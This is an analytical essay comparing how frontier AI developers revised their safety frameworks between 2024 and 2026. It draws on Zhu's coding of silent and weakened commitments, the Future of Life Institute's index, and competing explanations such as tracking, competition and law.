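Microsoft revised its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026, and the changelog links the update to SB 53, the EU Code and New York's RAISE Act. The table compares the 2025 and 2026 versions.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing how to improve the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Weaker, but about as specific |
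| Repeating the full assessment of a model | At least every six months | After "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile" | Weaker and vaguer |
| Publishing revisions | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days of adoption, if material | Firmer and more specific |
| Models covered | Those Microsoft expects to be at the frontier, or with over 10^26 operations in initial training | Those in scope of "applicable laws", plus heavily modified ones | More objective, but dependent on the laws |
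| Loss of control and harmful manipulation | Not on the list of tracked risks | On the list, without thresholds | Added, but vague |

Microsoft's changelog describes the first change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". But the obligations are minimums, and discussing the framework every six months would already satisfy a twelve-month rule, so Microsoft didn't have to halve the frequency. The legal minimum seems to have given it a respectable reason to do less, without making its promise noticeably harder to check. Zhu counts this change as only partly announced because "adjusting" doesn't show that the frequency fell.

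The second row is a clearer case of vaguer wording. Under the old promise, anyone with access to Microsoft's records could check whether it had repeated an assessment within six months. Now the company first decides whether a change is material. It still runs a quicker screening of covered models every six months, so the commitment remains partly checkable. Microsoft attributes the revision to "emerging industry standards", not to the law. Anthropic and OpenAI had already dropped or loosened their own testing triggers.

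Linking the framework's scope to the law removes some of Microsoft's discretion, but it also lets the scope change without any edit to the framework. If California raised its computing threshold, or Congress overrode the state's law, Microsoft's promise could cover fewer models, and trackers who compare successive versions of the framework would miss the change.

The two new risks show the limits of requiring frameworks to cover particular topics. For both, Microsoft writes that it is researching how to test models and set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria". A regulator could confirm that the framework mentions loss of control, but would not learn what test result would stop a release. Microsoft's answer may be honest, since the science of testing for loss of control is young. Meta nevertheless published provisional tests for the same risk two months later.

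Some of Microsoft's smaller edits are easy to miss. In 2025, it wrote that factors outside the model, such as the safeguards around it, would "then inform" the model's risk rating. In 2026, it changed this to "may also inform". It also removed a sentence about automatically monitoring models' written reasoning, which it had promised only "as appropriate". The changelog mentions neither edit, unless they fall under "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". Of the 21 material changes that Zhu found, nine weakened commitments, four strengthened them and eight added new ones. The changelog fully identified three of the 21.

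In both versions of its framework, Microsoft says that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment". This counts against the liability explanation, because a company mainly worried about fines would have good reason to soften that sentence first. However, Microsoft decides for itself whether a risk meets that condition, and it may not expect to face one soon, so the promise could constrain it less than it appears to.

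### Separate documents for regulators

Meta and Microsoft each put their voluntary and legal commitments in one framework. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance documents.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to detail how it planned to comply with SB 53. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and explains how the company would respond to an incident.

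Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its security audits, but the compliance framework has a counterpart, and Zhu classes the audits as relocated. The old passage described them in some detail, but Anthropic promised only to "develop plans" for them. The compliance framework states that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed", which is a firmer promise that a review will happen but gives much less detail about what it will involve.

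Anthropic did not make every passage less detailed when it wrote for regulators. According to its compliance framework's changelog, the company revised the threshold for automated research in July 2026 to match version 3.4 of its voluntary policy, published 16 days earlier. If fear of liability kept precise language out of legal documents, Anthropic would probably have left this threshold vague.

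Zhu found four versions of the compliance framework listed in the changelog, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its portal, so outsiders can't check how the framework developed. According to the changelog, for example, the company revised its risk tiers in March 2026 "to better align with our evolving threat models", but without the earlier text, they can't tell whether the new tiers are stricter or looser.

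A company might protect its ambitious promises by keeping two documents, one for its legal commitments and one for its more demanding goals. But the law may still cover the voluntary document. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which could also describe Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The law's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk isn't limited to the official framework either.

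OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, reproduced by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that logs edits to companies' online documents, OpenAI says the framework explains how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements". The disputed cybersecurity row remains relevant because OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

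In July, ConductAtlas recorded that OpenAI had removed a title line from the announcement page and that the word "Loading" had appeared. Automated trackers can catch edits this small, but not a reinterpretation like OpenAI's reading of the cybersecurity row.

### Little enforcement to learn from

Companies wrote all these texts with little idea of how strictly regulators would read them. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. In Europe, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied to new releases from August 2025. But the Commission could not enforce them, for example by demanding information or recalling models, until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had all published the versions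 discussed here by then.

The first court case over an unclear promise could change how companies write their safety frameworks. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If a judge treated frameworks the same way, hedging would protect companies less, and they would have more reason to be clear. If the judge instead required the attorney general to prove that a company had broken an unambiguous promise, lawyers would have a strong reason to remove the remaining numbers.

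## All the frameworks compared: did tracking cause the changes?

All seven developers that have revised their safety frameworks loosened at least one commitment after tracking began. This is weak evidence that tracking caused the changes, because competition, new laws and more capable models arrived during the same years. *Silent Revision*, which Zhu completed in September 2026, allows a fairer comparison because it applies one method to all seven developers.

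### How Zhu traced the revisions

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks (43 files), including some that were replaced without a change in version number. He also collected the developers' explanations of their revisions and nine companion documents, such as Anthropic's compliance framework. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had published only one labelled version each. The remaining developers had made 19 revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of them in full. Five of the other seven revisions were Anthropic updates that came with a redline.

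He worked in four steps:

1. He listed every commitment in the earlier version and looked for the passage on the same subject in the later one, even if the developer had moved or reworded it.
2. He recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, and then listed any new ones. Mixed changes counted as weakened.
3. He set aside changes that were not material, such as renumbering a threshold.
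4. He checked whether the developer's own account fully identified each remaining change, partly identified it or left it out.

This gave him 710 commitments to compare. He then calculated a "silent revision rate" for each revision, in a strict and a lenient form:

Strict rate = (changes left out + changes partly identified) / all material changes

Lenient rate = changes left out / all material changes

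OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for instance, contained 42 material changes. The company fully identified 18, partly identified 14 and left out 10. The strict rate counts both the partly identified and the omitted changes, which gives 24/42, or 57%. The lenient rate counts only the omitted changes, which gives 10/42, or 24%.

| Developer | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
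|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% | 27% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published | No account published |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Naver's additions are probably too high, because the only public English version of its 2024 framework is a summary page.

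### Three in four changes loosened a commitment

Zhu counted 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. (The table's columns add up to 307 because his figures for one Google DeepMind revision differ by one.) The share stays between 67% and 78% if any single developer is left out. The rule for mixed changes raises the share somewhat, but it would still be about 58% if all 54 of those changes had counted as strengthenings.

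The 75% figure leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. With these included, loosened commitments make up about 48% of all material changes. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks as a whole became less demanding, because each change counts equally. For example, Meta's new promise to publish a description of how its models should behave counts as much as its old promise to stop developing a critical model.

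Developers left many of these changes unidentified. Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. These rates depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. When he counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and treated a section as identified if the developer had identified any change in it, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

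Revisions with longer explanations did not have much lower rates of silent changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but 58 of the 86 material changes in that version were silent on the strict reading. Developers that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates, although with eight revisions this could be a coincidence.

### Were developers quieter about bad news?

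On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Most of the gap on the strict reading therefore comes from partly identified changes, such as the schedule that Microsoft said it was "adjusting".

Zhu considers two explanations. The first, drawn from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, is that nobody in a large organisation sees every change, so whoever writes the changelog omits the ones they don't know about. This would leave gaps in changelogs, but weakenings would be omitted no more often than improvements. The second is that companies maintain a public image that differs from what they do, so they advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu thinks the results fit the second explanation better, though he doesn't infer that anyone meant to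 hide anything.

Zhu's evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it look. Google DeepMind fully identified none of its 23 weakenings and 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without that company, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which supports his claim. But it is only two percentage points in Anthropic's version 3.0, and several of the other revisions had four or fewer strengthenings.

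### How far to trust the coding

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding with only Zhu's rulebook as instructions. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the others after spot-checking 45 of them and changing one. Codes from three further runs of Claude differed from his on 249 rows, so he reread those rows, had Claude recode them without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining disagreements himself.

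Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models' agreement with his codes was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and on its direction. It was about 0.6 on whether the developer had identified the change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

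The lenient rate is the least reliable of the main results. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu reread the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64% and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%.

No human coded the data independently of Zhu, who wrote the rules and had a hypothesis about the answer. Agreement among language models shows that they can apply his rules consistently, which is useful, but they might all share the same misreading. Anthropic's models also judged Anthropic's own policy, which creates a possible bias. They don't seem to have been lenient, since 88% of the changes to Anthropic's existing commitments count as weakenings, the second-highest share after OpenAI's.

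### Weaker is not the same as vaguer

Zhu did not code for vagueness, so his 75% is not the share of changes that made a commitment vaguer. His examples give a rough idea of the overlap. He prints the earlier and later wording of twelve changes, four of which removed a number. Three of these numbers were Anthropic's fourfold trigger for a full assessment, Google DeepMind's "2x" and xAI's limit on dishonesty. The fourth was from the South Korean company Naver, which had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance rose sixfold. In July 2026 Naver replaced this with separate criteria for a system's context, use and impact.

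Other changes clearly removed or weakened commitments without making them vaguer. Anthropic removed two commitments, one to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and one to delete a model's weights in certain security situations. Microsoft lengthened the interval between discussions of its framework, which made that commitment weaker but just as specific.

Zhu chose the examples to illustrate his points, so a third of them is not an estimate for all 230 weakenings. He says that thresholds "recurrently" lost a number but doesn't count how many of the 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds did this. Anyone could produce that count from his released coding sheet, which has the old and new wording side by side, by checking each pair for a number, a date, a named actor and a firm verb.

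### Four retreats from promises to pause

Zhu counts a promise to pause development as one commitment among hundreds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gives such promises much more attention. Its July 2026 edition reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels.

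Google DeepMind's retreat is the clearest case of a promise becoming vaguer and then disappearing. The institute compared three stages:

- In May 2024, the company wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" in some circumstances.
- In February 2025, it wrote that its response "may involve" doing so.
- From September 2025, its framework had no such promise.

Zhu did not trace the first of these revisions, so the move from "would" to "may" isn't in his totals.

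Anthropic and Meta made their promises both weaker and harder to check. OpenAI retreated less, because it kept its rule on halting development of Critical models. Microsoft, which the index does not grade, kept its promise to pause.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so a grade doesn't measure how specific a framework is. But they complained that thresholds are "rarely quantitative", a weakness that had persisted since earlier editions.

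Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel had a point of view. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and several panel members share its concerns. Its summary also attributes to "reviewers" the view that companies' retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but in the full text this is one reviewer's comment about Anthropic. The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts.

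The index also shows that a well-resourced tracker can miss an unexplained revision. Its grading sheets cover xAI's August 2025 framework, although xAI had published a new one that December without saying what had changed. Zhu warns that a score for a superseded text "measures a promise the developer no longer makes".

### Testing the timing

If tracking loosened the frameworks, we would expect developers to have loosened them less often before tracking began. We can't check this because AI Lab Watch launched in April 2024, and the earliest revision in Zhu's data is Anthropic's from October 2024. The data don't rule out that developers would have loosened 75% of the commitments they changed even without tracking, in which case tracking had no effect on that share.

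The closest available comparison is with the two frameworks that predate tracking, Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's beta. When the companies first revised them, 87% of the changes to existing commitments were weakenings, compared with 71% in the ten revisions where both versions came after tracking began. The monitoring hypothesis predicts this difference, since companies that made bold promises before anyone was checking would have the most to retract. But first drafts are also the most likely to contain mistakes. And the share was even higher, at 93%, in Anthropic's version 3.0, which revised a text written after tracking began.

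Tracking has also become more intense, and by September 2026 ConductAtlas was comparing daily copies of OpenAI's compliance framework page. If scrutiny drives loosening, the share of weakenings should have grown, but it was 78% in revisions published before January 2026 and 72% in those published since. The difference could be due to chance, and without Meta the later figure is 77%. More scrutiny might still have made the wording vaguer without making weakenings more common.

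### Comparing developers

The hypothesis also predicts that closely watched companies will change their wording more than obscure ones. In Zhu's data, all five developers graded by the index have revised their frameworks, while only two of the seven others have. That fits the prediction, but those five are also under the most commercial pressure and are probably the closest to dangerous capabilities.

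Among developers that did revise their frameworks, attention made little difference. About 75% of the changes the five graded companies made to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 71% at Microsoft and Naver. The second figure rests on only 28 changes, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, Microsoft and Naver both dropped fixed testing intervals even though the Future of Life Institute graded neither company.

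The trackers' reports also provide a rough test, because several companies received bad marks at the same time. In December 2025, the institute published a new edition of its index and SaferAI published its study of frameworks. Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, announced that company practices continued to fall far short. The companies' next major revisions went in different directions:

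| Developer | Next major revision | Share of changes to existing commitments that were weakenings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 93% |
| Meta | April 2026 | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | 38% |
| xAI | June 2026 | 71% |

Some of these companies had probably begun drafting before December. But if bad marks had a strong and uniform effect, we would expect the results to be closer together.

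Google DeepMind didn't even respond consistently to its own bad reviews. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced an earlier edition of the index in July 2025. Two months later, the company published version 3.0, in which most changes to existing commitments weakened them. After the criticism in December, it published version 3.1, in which most changes strengthened them. Someone who looked at only one of these episodes could conclude that scrutiny makes companies weaken their commitments or that it makes them strengthen them, depending on the episode.

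The Future of Life Institute expects improvement from its index, which it says exists to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies had answered. Tegmark has an obvious interest in saying so, and the index gives companies credit for answering. The response rate does suggest that companies care about their grades when improving them takes little effort. Repeated complaints about the lack of numbers have had much less effect, with Meta the main exception.

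### Weighing the other explanations

Competition has the most direct support as an explanation, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added clauses to their frameworks that let them take competitors' safeguards into account. The companies' public statements have moved the same way. In 2026, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, this would apply only if several well-resourced companies in different countries stopped together under verifiable terms, and the proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Competition can therefore make commitments vaguer as well as weaker, because outsiders can't easily check a commitment that depends on what competitors are doing in private. Competition less obviously explains why Google DeepMind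 deleted the names of three councils.

Being close to a threshold explains Anthropic's version 3.0 well, as it does xAI's removal of its capability thresholds after Grok 4 had exceeded some of them. It would also explain why most smaller developers have not changed their frameworks. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it apparently had not changed its framework by the time it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, although it was planning a rewrite. Naver is a better counterexample, because it dropped its numbers while its models were presumably much further from causing a catastrophe.

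Companies may have changed their commitments because they learned more, even though there were three weakenings for every strengthening. New evidence should sometimes show that a rule was too lax, but if companies were too optimistic in 2023 about how well they could measure danger, honest corrections would mostly loosen the text. OpenAI's reason for no longer repeating capability tests on safeguarded models is a convincing example. Learning explains changes to tests and thresholds much better than it explains the addition of "may" to a promise to notify the police.

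Fear of fines probably played a smaller part. The share of weakenings did not rise after California's law took effect, and Meta added numbers. The strict rate of silent changes went from 60% to 67%, so there is no sign that the law made companies more open about their revisions. Three revisions before the law and five after are too few to show that it made them less open. The law does seem to have shaped particular passages, such as Microsoft's move to a twelve-month schedule.

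Politics is the easiest of these explanations to overrate. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* notes that version 3.0 coincided with a meeting at which US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told Anthropic to relax its limits on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. But those limits are separate from the promise to pause, and according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the demand and lost the contract. The company's first revision is also hard to attribute to the change of government. It came out in October 2024, before Donald Trump's election, yet 82% of its changes to existing commitments weakened them.

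Tracking explains vague wording better than competition or cost does. A company that wants to do less for either of those reasons could say so precisely, but one that fears being caught breaking a commitment has a reason to choose words that nobody can check. A company that is unsure what its tests mean also has a reason to avoid numbers, even if nobody is watching. Google DeepMind's move from "would" to "may" fits both the tracking and the uncertainty explanations.

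### Why nobody can settle it yet

The cleanest test would compare tracked frameworks with untracked ones, but there are no untracked ones. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's public index, links to even the frameworks of companies that attract little attention. Companies without a framework can't serve as the comparison group because they have no text to compare.

Comparing commitments within the same framework is more promising. A researcher could mark the ones that a tracker had criticised, or accused the company of breaking, before each revision. If 60% of those lost a number, date or named actor, compared with 20% of the others, the monitoring hypothesis would have much better support than it does now. Competition, politics and the law affect the whole document, so they would be less likely to produce that difference.

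Even this comparison would be flawed, because trackers don't choose their targets at random. They concentrate on promises about pausing, thresholds and outside testing, which are also the most expensive to keep, so a company might loosen those first simply to save money. Trackers could get around this by drawing lots, as Pagella Politica did in Italy, to decide which of several equally important clauses to publicise before a revision.
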